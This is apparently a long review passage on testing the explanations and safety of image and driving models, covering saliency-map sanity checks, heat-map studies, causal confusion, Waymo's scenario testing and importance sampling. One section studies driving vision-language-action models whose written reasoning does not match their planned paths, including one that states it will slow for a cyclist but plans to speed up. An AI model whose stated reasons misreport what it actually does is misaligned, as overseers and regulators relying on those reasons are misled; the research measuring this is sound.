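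After the researchers had scrambled several blocks of layers, the integrated gradients map for a photo of a bird still showed the bird's outline. But the signs of the scores, which show whether a pixel counted for or against the answer, had become unrelated to the original ones almost as soon as the scrambling began, and someone looking at the map could easily miss that change.

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a network could only memorize them. These networks matched the shuffled labels on more than 95% of the training images but did no better than chance on new images. The integrated gradients map still showed the shape of a handwritten digit, and an analyst could have mistaken it for a map from a working model.

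If the company with the braking model used a method that fails the first test, its heat map of the man on the curb would look the same whether the model was trained or had random weights. Passing the test does not show that a method is accurate, because a map can change with the model and still be wrong.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that the choice of images had distorted the results. A picture of a single handwritten digit has nothing to highlight except the digit, so the maps from a trained network and a random one may match even if the method is fine. They built tasks in which the two maps should differ. In one, each image paired two photos, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the photo from a designated group of classes, here the espresso, determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed this test because it highlighted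 only the espresso for the trained network and both photos for the random one.

Their examples show that guided backpropagation can respond to what a model has learned, but not that it does so on ordinary photos. The evidence is mostly example maps judged by eye. A later study by Adebayo and others again found that guided backpropagation and several related methods were insensitive to a network's upper layers, and cited a mathematical proof that supports this finding. Yona and Greenfeld agree that nobody should use a map that doesn't depend on the model, but they worry more that the test is too easy to pass to help anyone choose between methods.

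### Whether maps help people find faults

*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) planted faults in image classifiers. For one fault, the researchers put every bird in the training images on a sky background and every dog in a bamboo forest. The trained network could sort backgrounds with no animal in them with 97% accuracy, so it had learned to use the backgrounds. The saliency maps highlighted them. The maps were much less useful for another fault, in which 10% of the training images had the wrong label. Maps for these images looked much the same whether the network had learned the right label or the wrong one.

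The researchers then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. The testers saw images, predictions and one of three kinds of saliency map, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for sale. For a sound model, the median ratings with the three kinds of map were 4, 4 and 3. For a model that relied on backgrounds, they were 2, 2 and 3. Most testers noticed that the map highlighted the wrong part of the image, but some recommended the model anyway.

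The testers were firmer in rejecting models that gave wrong answers, such as one whose top layer had random weights. They based these rejections mainly on the answers, which are behavioral evidence, even though they could see the maps. This may be because most people can check a dog's breed for themselves. Adebayo and colleagues say it is unclear whether people would also rely on the answers in a field they know nothing about.

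A developer often doesn't know what fault to look for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this situation with models that had learned to rely on a planted cue. One model estimated bone age from hand X-rays, and the researchers had added a hospital's tag to all the training images of children before puberty. Other models relied on stripes or on a blurred background.

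When an image contained the tag, maps from the faulty models usually highlighted it. Maps from sound models often highlighted it too, even though the tag did not affect those models' answers. The methods performed poorly on the blurred background in every condition. If a reviewer looked only at images without the tag, the maps gave no clear sign that a tag would change the answer.

The study measured this last problem by comparing maps from faulty and sound models on the same ordinary images. For bone age, three of the four methods scored between 0.35 and 0.39 for similarity, which is weak on the paper's scale, so the maps differed somewhat. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) also compares explanations from models with and without a planted cue, and argues that some methods may detect unknown cues. But a reviewer usually has only one model and no sound version to compare it with.

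Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment. They warned some participants about possible misleading cues. The table gives the median ratings, where 5 means "definitely."

| What participants saw | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
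|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Without a warning, people who saw saliency maps rated the faulty model 3, while those who saw only predictions rated it 4. The maps seem to have made people a little more cautious, but not enough to reject the model. Only the group given both a warning and concept scores rejected it. Concept scores measure how much an output depends on a concept that the user has named in advance, so the user must already have identified the cue, which is the hardest part of finding the fault.

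The researchers identified faulty models by testing their behavior, not by using maps. They added each cue to images that lacked it and counted how often the answer switched to the class linked to that cue. They called a model faulty if this happened more than 85% of the time, and sound if it happened less than 10% of the time for every cue. A company that suspects its braking model of relying on crosswalk stripes can likewise edit the stripes in or out and measure how often its model's answer changes, which a map would not show.

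The faults in these studies could all arise by accident. People can also make explanations misleading on purpose, which is a further reason for caution when a company supplies its own saliency maps.

### Heat maps and radiologists

Doctors can mark where a disease appears on an X-ray, which gives researchers a reference for judging heat maps. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) tested seven saliency methods on networks that detect ten conditions. Two radiologists outlined each condition as the reference, and a separate group of radiologists did the same task to show how well people agree. The researchers counted only images in which the network had correctly found the condition, so that wrong diagnoses would not lower the maps' scores.

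Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven methods, but its overlap with the reference outlines was on average 26.6% worse than the second group's. It was 29.4% worse on an easier measure, which only requires the brightest point of the map to fall inside the outline. It did worst on conditions that were small, had complex shapes or appeared in several places at once. For lung lesions, its overlap was 76.2% worse.

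*Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time*, Harvard Medical School's summary of the published study, slightly overstates the result when it says that heat maps "consistently underperformed." Grad-CAM had better overlap than the radiologists for two of the ten conditions, atelectasis (partial lung collapse) and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid). Maps also tended to be more accurate when the network was more confident.

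The network was very good at detecting support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, but its saliency maps often peaked elsewhere in the image. Given one image with a device and one without, the network would score the first higher about 97% of the time, yet the brightest point of the map fell on the device in only 36% of images. Saporta and colleagues say it is hard to know whether the model or the map is responsible for such errors. The network may have relied on something else in the image that tends to accompany these devices, or it may have used the devices themselves while Grad-CAM highlighted the wrong place. This matters to a hospital because a model that relies on accompanying clues could fail on patients who don't have them. The hospital could check by testing the network on images that show the devices without those clues.

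## Experiments on driving models that show or state their reasons

Researchers can check a driving model's explanation by editing the road scene and measuring whether the steering or planned path changes. The earliest of these experiments tested heat maps over camera images. Many newer models also write a sentence about why they are about to brake or turn, and researchers have recently begun to test whether those sentences are closely connected to how the models drive.

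### Heat maps and the steering angle

Nvidia's PilotNet, a network trained on recordings of human drivers, turned a picture of the road into a steering angle. To find which parts of the picture mattered, Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues averaged the activations in each convolutional layer (*Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning*, 2017). Starting from the top layer, they enlarged each average to the size of the one below and multiplied the two, so that only places active at every level stayed bright. The resulting maps highlighted lane markings, parked cars and the grass at the edge of the road, but not a crosswalk line.

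Bojarski and colleagues then tested the maps by dividing each image into the highlighted regions, with a 30-pixel margin, and the background. They shifted one part sideways, kept the other fixed, and recorded the steering output. Across 200 images, shifting the highlighted regions changed the median output nearly as much as shifting the whole image, while shifting the background changed it much less. This is good evidence that the maps marked what mattered for steering in typical images. However, the maps could have been wrong for a few images without much effect on the median, and PilotNet only steered, so the result doesn't apply to braking.

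In *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, Kim and Canny (2017) built an attention layer into a steering network and used about 16 hours of driving video. They grouped the bright areas of each attention map into blobs, blacked out one blob at a time in the camera image, and reran the network. They classed a blob as spurious if the steering prediction got no worse without it, as happened with 62% of the blobs in one dataset and 58% in another. Kim and Canny think the network has to attend to anything that could matter, such as the trees and bushes where road signs often stand, before its later layers identify what is there.

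They consider attention maps suitable explanations, and they removed the spurious blobs before showing anyone a map. But they found those blobs by masking regions, which is a behavioral test, as is making a counterfactual explanation. They used the attention map only to choose which regions to mask.

Masking part of a camera image with a black patch makes the image unlike anything in the training data, so the network may be reacting to the patch rather than to the missing object. Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *What Do They See?*, avoided this problem by using an image generator to remove objects and fill in a plausible background. They made about 3,000 images from 210 street scenes, removing one object in each image, and measured how far each removal moved the path planned by Nvidia's Alpamayo 1.

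Some of the results make sense. Removing a red traffic light moved the path by 0.76 meters on average, compared with 0.23 meters for a green one. Other results are odd. In one scene the most influential object was a tennis racket, and in another the model responded more to a pedestrian who had already crossed than to one stepping into its path. When Panda and colleagues repeated the runs with three random seeds, only about 6% of objects kept the same rank within their scene. They suspect that the model combines cues, so if a pedestrian and two red lights are all reasons to stop, removing one of them changes little. Their setup may have added to the instability, because they gave the model a single still image and blanked every camera except the front one.

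### Causal confusion

A model that learns by imitating human drivers can also learn to rely on something that accompanies the right action without causing it. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. The light predicts braking very well in the recordings, so a network that sees the dashboard can learn to brake when the light is on. Once the network is driving, nothing turns the light on until it brakes, so it fails to brake for a pedestrian. A network trained with the dashboard covered has to rely on the view of the road, and drives well.

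Real networks have shown the same pattern as the dashboard thought experiment. De Haan and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers trained two networks to drive in a realistic video game and gave only one of them the car's recent path. That network was better at predicting human driving in recordings it had not seen, but it drove worse. It averaged 6.5 collisions and 2.9 interventions, compared with 3.4 and 1.3 for the network without the history, though results varied widely around these averages. In their own tests, de Haan and colleagues added the previous action to the input of networks that played simple games. In Pong, this reduced the error on recorded games but also lowered the score in actual play.

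A heat map that highlighted the dashboard would be a useful warning. It would help less if the misleading cue were the car's recent motion, which has no location in the image. The example also shows that behavioral evidence can mislead. A developer who tested the network only on recorded drives would have seen excellent results, because the fault appears when the network's own actions determine what it sees next.

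De Haan and colleagues' remedy also requires intervention. They train one network that can ignore any chosen set of inputs. To find which inputs it should ignore, they either ask an expert what to do in selected situations or let different versions act and compare their scores. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) lists more recent cases, including networks that receive the car's speed as an input and learn that a stopped car stays stopped. It describes causal confusion as "a standing hazard" that researchers have so far had to fix one case at a time or with expensive help from experts.

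### Whether a model does what it writes

A vision-language-action model takes in camera images and text, writes a reasoning trace, and plans a path for the car. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested whether the path depends on the trace in four such models: AutoVLA, ORION, and Nvidia's Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo-1.5. They used 799 scenes from the DriveLM dataset and 349 driving events from the PhysicalAI-AV dataset.

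The researchers let each model write its reasoning trace, edited it, and had the model plan a path from the edited text and the original images. In some edits, they deleted the text or replaced it with meaningless filler of the same length. In others, they changed the decision, for example from "nudge left" to "nudge right." To change it, they had a language model rewrite it, negated it with a fixed template, or pasted in a decision from another scene.

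Even a harmless change of wording can shift a model's output slightly. Manalu and colleagues therefore paraphrased each trace as well and subtracted the effect of the paraphrase:

$$\Delta_T = D(a_T, a_{\text{self}}) - D(a_{\text{para}}, a_{\text{self}})$$

Here $a_{\text{self}}$ is the path planned from the model's own trace, $a_T$ the path after edit $T$, and $a_{\text{para}}$ the path after the paraphrase. $D$ is the average distance between matching points on two paths. For comparison, blanking the cameras moved the paths by 2.4 to 3.3 meters on average. The table gives each edit's effect as a percentage of the effect of blanking the cameras.

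| Model and dataset | Text deleted | Filler | Decision rewritten | Decision negated | Decision from another scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 19% | 17% | 8% | 1% | 1% |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 26% | 17% | 10% | 1% | 4% |
| ORION, DriveLM | 7% | 8% | −1% | 4% | 1% |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 7% | 1% | 15% | 3% | 2% |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0% | 3% | 19% | 18% | 14% |

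Removing the text affected AutoVLA and ORION more than changing its meaning did. This is not very surprising for ORION, because its planner receives an internal summary instead of the written words. Alpamayo-1.5 responded most consistently to changes in meaning, and a false reason can change its planned path. But deleting its reasoning trace had no more effect than paraphrasing it, and the model plans much the same path without a written reason.

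Blanking the cameras is a drastic change, so an effect a fifth as large may still matter on the road. When the researchers rewrote the decision in Alpamayo-1.5's trace, the end of the path moved 2.1 meters (about the width of a car) more than it did after a paraphrase. A weak response to edited text can also be a good thing. If the trace is edited to read that the way is clear while the cameras show a pedestrian, a safe model should go by the cameras. But then the car brakes because of the image, regardless of the trace, and a regulator learns little about future braking from reading the trace.

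Manalu and colleagues also edited the images. In 425 cases, across every model except ORION, they erased the object that the trace gave as the reason for the maneuver, then let the model write a new trace and plan a new path. The new traces never cited the missing object, so the text does respond to what the cameras show. But the path did not always follow the new text. In one case, Alpamayo-1.5 changed its stated plan from nudging right around a stopped truck to nudging left because of another vehicle, yet its planned path stayed about the same. The paper gives examples of these mismatches but doesn't count them, so it isn't clear how common they are.

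### Whether stated and actual direction agree

Manalu and colleagues counted mismatches between traces and planned paths, using unedited traces and images. For every scene with a left or right move in the trace, they checked whether the planned path ended on that side. AutoVLA's path matched the trace in 187 of 202 scenes (93%) on DriveLM and 66 of 74 (89%) on PhysicalAI-AV. Alpamayo-1.5's path matched in 71 of 155 scenes (46%) and Alpamayo-R1's in 59 of 121 (49%), about the rate expected by chance.

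The end of the path may not be a fair measure of direction for the Alpamayo models. The published examples of their traces describe small nudges around a stopped truck or construction barriers. A car that nudges left around a truck and then returns to its lane ends up roughly where it would have been without the nudge. If the road bends to the right, the car ends up on the right even though it did what the trace described. Some of the 84 scenes in which Alpamayo-1.5's path seemed to contradict its trace are therefore probably not contradictions. AutoVLA's left and right paths on DriveLM ended 7 meters apart at the median, which suggests that many were turns at intersections. The endpoint is a good measure of direction for those turns.

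Even so, some nudges should still have been under way when the planned path ended, which would have separated the endpoints. The median endpoints of Alpamayo-1.5's "left" and "right" paths differed by only 1 centimeter, and those of Alpamayo-R1 by 27 centimeters. A better test would measure each path's largest sideways distance from the center of the lane.

AutoVLA's text and path nearly always agree on direction, yet changing the meaning of the text had little effect on the path. This may be because AutoVLA also receives a driving instruction as input, which could determine both what it writes and where it steers. The text may still be useful for forecasting its direction. But the only way to know that the forecast is right 93% of the time is to compare many samples of the text with the paths that followed, and that comparison is behavioral evidence.

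### Training models to give consistent reasons

In an earlier study, *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) trained driving models with and without reasoning traces, camera images and the background information they receive as text. According to Manalu and colleagues' summary, planning could remain strong without the traces, and even without the images, but got worse without the background text. Song and colleagues proposed that the reasoning is a "byproduct rather than a causal mediator" of the plan.

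Manalu and colleagues object that comparing separately trained models can't show what any one of them does with its trace. A model that never learned to write traces may have found another way to plan the same path. The result for images is troubling because, if a model can do well on recorded drives without seeing the road, a high score on such drives is weak evidence of safe driving, as one would expect from the work on causal confusion.

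Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, asked whether better driving comes with better reasoning. Developers usually train these models to imitate annotated drives, then use reinforcement learning to reward paths close to the human driver's. Foutter and colleagues used 200 samples to compare versions of Alpamayo from before and after reinforcement learning. For each sample, an annotator judged whether the two versions' reasoning traces differed in substance and whether each trace fitted the scene.

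Reinforcement learning improved the sideways accuracy of the path most reliably when it also improved the trace. But accuracy also rose when neither trace fitted the scene, and when the trace from before the training was better. Foutter and colleagues call the link between trace quality and path accuracy inconclusive, which is reasonable for 200 samples split into several small groups.

They also explain why agreement between a trace and a path is not enough. They divide a trace into a description of the scene, a justification, and a decision such as "yield" or "turn right." They then check five links, including whether the description fits the image and whether the path carries out the decision. A trace is consistent if all five links hold:

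$$\mathcal{F} = R_1 \times R_2 \times R_3 \times R_4 \times R_5$$

Each $R$ is 1 if the link holds and 0 if it doesn't, so a single broken link makes the product 0. They define a model as mechanistically faithful if the image affects the path only through the trace. If someone changes the decision in the trace from "keep lane" to "turn right," the car must then turn right. They prove that a faithful model would pass all five checks, assuming the checks are perfect, so a failed check can reveal an unfaithful trace. Passing all five doesn't prove that a model is faithful, because it could plan its path directly from the image and write a trace to match.

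This definition is too strict for any practical driving model to meet. The words "turn right" don't give the curb's position, so the planner has to get it from the image. But if the planner uses the image directly, it can also get the reason for the turn from there, and the written reason may then have no effect on the path.

Foutter and colleagues then trained a driving model for consistency. They built a small model called Pinocchio to check the five links, using labels from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and rewarded the driving model for traces that Pinocchio rated as consistent. On about 20,000 scenes from Germany, 61% of the driving model's traces passed all five checks, compared with 43% for a model rewarded only for accurate paths and 57.5% for one rewarded for reasoning like an expert. The model trained for consistency was slightly less accurate, with an average path error about 4% higher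 than that of the model trained only for accuracy.

Nearly four in ten traces still failed at least one check. Gemini also graded the results, so some of the gain may come from learning what Gemini rates highly. Gemini's labels had agreed with the majority of human annotators in 87% to 95% of cases, depending on the link.

Foutter and colleagues also used Gemini to add hazards, such as fires, oncoming vehicles and falling cyclists, to 66 scenes. The model trained for consistency planned a suitable path in 32% of them and wrote a suitable trace in 18%. It did both, with the trace and the path in agreement, in five scenes (7.6%), compared with three (4.6%) for Alpamayo-1.5. The 1.6-fold improvement that the paper reports is therefore a difference of two scenes.

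In one scene, the model trained only for accuracy wrote that it should slow down for a cyclist but planned to speed up. None of the models had trained on AI-generated images, and Foutter and colleagues treat the results only as a rough indication. For a safety case, though, the planned paths matter more than the reasoning traces, and even the best model's path was unsuitable in about two thirds of the scenes.

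### Using heat maps to find failures

Heat maps have been more useful as a signal for finding failures. *ThirdEye* (Stocco, Nunes and colleagues, 2022) monitors a driving network's saliency heat maps and raises an alarm when they look unusual. The network was a PilotNet-type lane-keeping model driving in a simulator. ThirdEye makes a map for each camera frame and reduces it to a number, such as how much the map has changed since the previous frame. It learns the usual range of this number from driving in sunny weather. During a drive, it raises an alarm if the highest value in a short window is above the level that 95% of normal windows stay below.

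Stocco and colleagues tested the ThirdEye monitor on laps in darkness, rain, snow and fog, and on laps in which they had deliberately added faults to the network. The car left the road 349 times. The best version of ThirdEye gave a warning before 99% of these failures, and it performed about as well three seconds ahead as one second ahead. A monitor that examined only the camera images caught 86%. The difference was largest for the faulty networks, where ThirdEye caught 100% of failures and the other monitor caught 74%, probably because a faulty network can fail on a road that looks normal.

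In these tests, 44% of ThirdEye's alarms were correct. The share would be much lower in ordinary driving, because failures are rarer. The threshold allows false alarms in 5% of normal windows, which means about three a minute if each window lasts one second, as in the tests. The study covers only one type of network and one simulator, so a company would have to repeat the measurements on its own car.

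Heat maps can also help a developer choose what to test. *XMutant* (Chen, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) used them to design difficult roads for a similar lane-keeping network. The tool runs the simulated car along a road and records where the heat map changes most from frame to frame. It then usually picks one of those stretches, bends it a little more, and runs the car again, repeating this until the car leaves the road or the budget runs out.

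The researchers compared nine versions of XMutant with an existing tool that bends the road at random places, using 55 roads that the car had at first driven without trouble. After ten rounds of changes, the random tool had made the car fail on 51% of the roads, and the versions of XMutant had made it fail on 58% to 87%. After 40 rounds, the random tool had reached 95%, and no version of XMutant did better. The heat maps therefore helped the researchers find failures sooner, but not more of them in the end. Using the maps to choose which way to bend the road had no consistent benefit.

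XMutant also found handwritten digits that the network misread much faster than the random method did, but human judges thought only about 70% of the altered digits still showed the original number. Some of the network's "errors" may therefore have been reasonable readings. The driving test avoids this problem because a car that leaves the road has clearly failed.

Chen and colleagues point out that their method, XMutant, does not need faithful explanations. A misleading map wastes some test drives, but the simulator still shows whether the car stayed on the road. ThirdEye similarly requires only that the maps look different before a failure, for whatever reason. The researchers could show that both tools worked because they had records of actual failures to compare them with. Neither record gives the car's failure rate in use. XMutant, for example, made each road harder until the car left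 it, which is not how real roads are chosen.

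## Scenario tests of automated vehicles

XMutant searched for roads that would make one network fail. A regulator deciding whether to approve a car needs tests that cover more situations, including dangerous ones that a test car might not encounter in years of driving, and a standard for how well the car should handle them. In scenario-based testing, engineers list the situations a car may face in its operational design domain, stage them in a simulator, on a test track or on the road, and check whether the car's behavior meets a pass criterion.

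### From a description to a test case

A scenario starts as a description in words, such as "a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van." Engineers then give a range to each quantity that can vary, such as the car's speed and its distance from the pedestrian. Choosing one value from each range produces a concrete case that anyone can repeat. The German PEGASUS project called these three levels functional, logical and concrete scenarios, and international standards now use the same terms.

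*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes how the robotaxi company Waymo used this method before it started driverless service in San Francisco and central Phoenix. Waymo's engineers describe scenarios with a fixed vocabulary of road users, positions, road features and maneuvers. They drop combinations that can't lead to a conflict, such as two cars approaching from opposite directions and both turning right. They then compare the list with police records and with video of human drivers' crashes and near-crashes to see whether they have missed a known type of crash.

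Nobody can run every concrete case. With 41 car speeds, 51 distances, 8 walking speeds, 10 kinds of lighting and 20 kinds of clothing, the parked van scenario alone would have more than three million cases. Waymo instead picks cases to represent each kind of danger. For example, when a car pulls out of a driveway, it hardly matters whether the road has two lanes or five in the direction of travel, but parked cars that block the view may matter a lot.

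Waymo ran the evaluation entirely in simulation. For most cases, staff first acted out the situation on a closed track, with real vehicles or mannequins, and recorded the sensor data. They could replay the recording to each new version of the software, and change the other vehicles' positions or speeds to make the situation more urgent. They built cases too dangerous to stage, such as those at high speed, entirely from simulated sensor data. The final set had over 13,000 scenarios, 48% of which involved a possible conflict with a pedestrian or cyclist.

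### A worked case with a parked van

Suppose a car is traveling at 50 km/h when a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van and freezes in the car's lane. The car passes the test if it avoids any collision that a careful human driver would have avoided. As an illustration, we can model that driver with figures from UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems, although the regulation applies them to conflicts with other vehicles. The driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognize the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. The braking then builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 m/s².

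The stopping distance is

$$d = v\,t_r + \left(v\,t_b - \frac{a\,t_b^2}{6}\right) + \frac{(v - a\,t_b/2)^2}{2a}$$

where $v$ is the car's speed in meters per second, $t_r$ the reaction time of 1.15 seconds, $t_b$ the 0.6 seconds in which braking builds up, and $a$ the full deceleration. The car covers about 16 meters before the brakes come on, 8 while braking builds up and 9 under full braking, for a total of 33.

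The table compares this driver with two automated cars that have the same brakes. Car A starts to brake 0.5 seconds after the pedestrian appears and car B after 1.8 seconds.

| Distance to pedestrian | Careful driver | Car A | Car B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | hits at 48 km/h | hits at 27 km/h | hits at 50 km/h |
| 30 m | hits at 23 km/h | stops | hits at 47 km/h |
| 40 m | stops | stops | hits at 19 km/h |

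Car A passes every case because it hits the pedestrian only where the careful driver would have too. Car B fails only at 40 meters. It does worst relative to the careful driver at 30 meters, where both hit the pedestrian but Car B is going twice as fast. The test doesn't penalize this because it counts only avoidable collisions. Testers can fix this by comparing injuries as well as collisions.

The firm requirement on pedestrians in Regulation 157 does not cover this case because, like the EU rule, it applies only to an unobstructed pedestrian. UNECE acknowledges in the regulation that a system may not be able to avoid every collision in other conditions. Testers therefore use reference drivers to decide how much to expect of the car in those conditions.

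### Reference drivers

A reference driver is a mathematical model of how a competent person would react. Regulation 157 uses two to separate crashes that an automated car should prevent from those it can't be expected to prevent. The first has the fixed reaction times used above. When another car cuts in, it begins to react once that car's center is more than 0.375 meters from the middle of its lane, and it brakes only if a collision is less than two seconds away. The second is designed to anticipate a collision and brake in proportion to the risk.

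*Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024) tested both models on 38 real near-crashes in which a car had cut in sharply. The recordings came from an American study of more than 3,000 volunteers. The researchers reconstructed the movements of both cars and replaced the human driver's braking with each model's. If nobody had reacted, 24 of the 38 events would have ended in a crash.

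The first model did not brake in four of the 38 events, none of which led to a crash. In the other 34, it braked half a second later than the human driver at the median. It crashed in three of these, where the other car moved sideways quickly and the model's fixed delay left it too little time. The second model never crashed and braked 0.7 seconds earlier than people at the median, but it often reacted to slight movements within a lane, and once to a car two lanes away.

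A manufacturer that relied on the first model could therefore classify a crash as unpreventable even though an ordinary driver had avoided it. The second model could hold a car to a standard that no careful person meets. The sample is small and covers only one kind of conflict. It also excludes crashes, which favors the human drivers, but only three of the 685 events it was drawn from were crashes. Most of the drivers were under 35, and they were probably not unusually careful, so a model of a careful driver should at least have matched them.

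Waymo's reference driver is a model called NIEON, for "non-impaired, eyes on conflict." Its reaction time depends on how quickly the danger becomes apparent, based on data from attentive human drivers. Waymo simulates NIEON braking alone, swerving left and swerving right, and uses the best of the three results. No real driver is always attentive or always picks the best maneuver, so NIEON is a more demanding standard than an average driver. But Waymo also chooses how fast NIEON reacts, and so sets the standard for its own system. It uses a faster version of NIEON for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists.

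Kusano and colleagues sorted the 13,000 scenarios into 35 groups by type of conflict. To pass, Waymo's system had to have no more collisions and no more events likely to cause serious injury than NIEON in every group. Grouping prevents good results with cars from hiding bad ones with cyclists. The system passed, but the paper does not give collision counts for each group, so a reader can't tell by how much.

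### Reconstructions of fatal crashes

Waymo also tested its system on simulated fatal crashes. In *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021) started with all 107 fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, from 2008 to 2017. An engineering firm reconstructed the 91 that had enough material. The researchers then excluded cases that Waymo's service did not cover, such as heavy trucks and faster roads, which left 72 crashes. They replaced one vehicle at a time with Waymo's system, which gave 91 simulations.

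In 52 of these, the system replaced the driver who had made the first unexpected move, and it avoided every crash. That result is less impressive than it sounds, because the system mostly had to obey traffic signals, yield and keep to the speed limit (Claims Journal, 2021). In the other 39, it replaced the driver who had to respond. It avoided 32 of those crashes (82%) and made four less severe. In the remaining three, another vehicle hit it from behind, as in the original crash.

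A follow-up study, *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2022), added the reference driver, NIEON, and excluded the three rear-end crashes. In 20 of the remaining 36, Waymo's system avoided trouble through ordinary careful driving, without an emergency maneuver. In the other 16, it avoided 12 collisions and NIEON avoided 10. Waymo's system reduced the estimated risk of serious injury by 93%, compared with 84% for NIEON, mainly because it reacted sooner.

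A difference of two crashes is too small to show that the system is better in general than an attentive human. The comparison also covers only the emergency, because NIEON takes over from Waymo's system when the conflict begins and starts with that system's speed and position. In one crash, Waymo's system had been driving a little faster than the human, so the estimated injury risk with NIEON was slightly higher than in the original crash. If a system approached intersections too fast, its reference driver would too, and the comparison would not reveal the fault.

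The biggest limitation is that all these crashes happened to human drivers, many of whom the police reported as impaired. Software can't be impaired by alcohol, but it can fail in ways that people don't, such as not recognizing a pedestrian in a carnival costume. A set of human crashes contains few or no such failures. Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge that the crashes may not represent those an automated fleet would have, and warn against judging the system by this set alone, since developers could tune the software to it.

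### Missing situations

Engineers can't test a situation that nobody has listed. Waymo checked its library of test scenarios against events from its own road tests. When a test driver took over from the system, staff simulated what would have happened if the driver had not. They reviewed 419 simulated collisions in which the system was responding to someone else's mistake, and the library had no matching scenario for 106 (25%). In 46 of those 106, a vehicle had left a parking space or driveway in a way the engineers had not foreseen.

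Kusano and colleagues take this as a sign that the library already covered most situations, and Waymo added the missing ones. But the engineers had drawn on years of testing and several crash databases and still missed a quarter of the events. Adding 106 events does not show how many others are missing. To estimate that, it would help to know how often new road tests turn up events that the library lacks. A safety case that reports this rate, and shows it falling, is more informative to a regulator than one that reports only the size of the library.

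Waymo keeps its scenario library fairly stable so that it can compare one software version with the next. Adaptive testing instead picks each new case based on how the car did on earlier ones, as XMutant did with the help of heat maps. This is better at finding unknown failures, but results are hard to compare when the cases differ between versions. Waymo uses other simulations to look for unknown failures. It also tests for sensor faults and other breakdowns outside this program.

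### How realistic the simulator is

A pass in simulation is only as reliable as the simulator. Before each launch, Waymo repeats about 70 scenarios on a test track with the same software. The simulator must produce at least as many collisions as the track does, so that any error overstates the number of collisions. In most runs, the simulated car must also be level with or ahead of the real one, so that the simulator does not overstate how well the car brakes. When Waymo ran the whole evaluation about ten times with the same software, the results hardly changed.

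These checks are sensible, but 70 scenarios are about half a percent of the library. They are limited to conflicts with soft targets, such as mannequins of pedestrians and cyclists, because hitting a real car would be dangerous. The track tests therefore provide little direct evidence about high-speed conflicts with other vehicles, and Waymo is more likely to have simulated those conflicts from scratch.

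Simulating the behavior of other people is harder still. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) describes a problem with simulating a drive as if the test driver had not taken over. If the simulated car brakes, the recorded car behind it keeps moving as it did in reality and may appear to drive straight through it, although a real driver might have braked. Waymo therefore has to model the driver behind as well, and whether the event counts as a collision depends on that model. This affects many of the published results, because 29 of the 47 contacts that Waymo reported for 2019 happened only in simulation. People may also behave differently around an automated car than around a human driver, which Claims Journal mentions as a limitation of the Chandler study.

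### Oversampling dangerous cases

Even with a perfect simulator, the share of scenarios that a car passes does not give its failure rate, because it ignores the operational profile. Kusano and colleagues say that Waymo does not weight its scenarios by how often they occur, and that the program does not try to estimate a crash rate.

Testers can estimate a rate if they know the profile. They run dangerous cases far more often than these occur in traffic, then correct for having done so. Statisticians call this importance sampling:

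$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\{\text{crash}_i\}\,\frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of tests, $P(x_i)$ is how often case $x_i$ occurs in real traffic, and $Q(x_i)$ is how often the testers run it. Each crash counts in proportion to $P(x_i)/Q(x_i)$.

For example, suppose a pedestrian steps out at close range in 1 of 10,000 real encounters, but in half of 10,000 tests. Each crash in those 5,000 tests then has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. If the car crashes in 100 of those tests and in none of the other 5,000, the estimated rate is 100 × 0.0002/10,000, or two crashes per million encounters. Without oversampling, the testers would have needed about 50 million encounters to see 100 crashes, 5,000 times as many as they ran.

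Feng, Sun and colleagues applied this idea to whole drives in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, published in *Nature* in 2023. They trained the simulated vehicles around the car to behave normally most of the time and make a dangerous move at selected moments. Since almost all driving is uneventful, they trained these vehicles only on the critical stretches and removed the rest from the data. They then tested a real automated car on physical tracks while a computer added virtual traffic to what the car perceived. The method estimated crash rates 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary driving would have.

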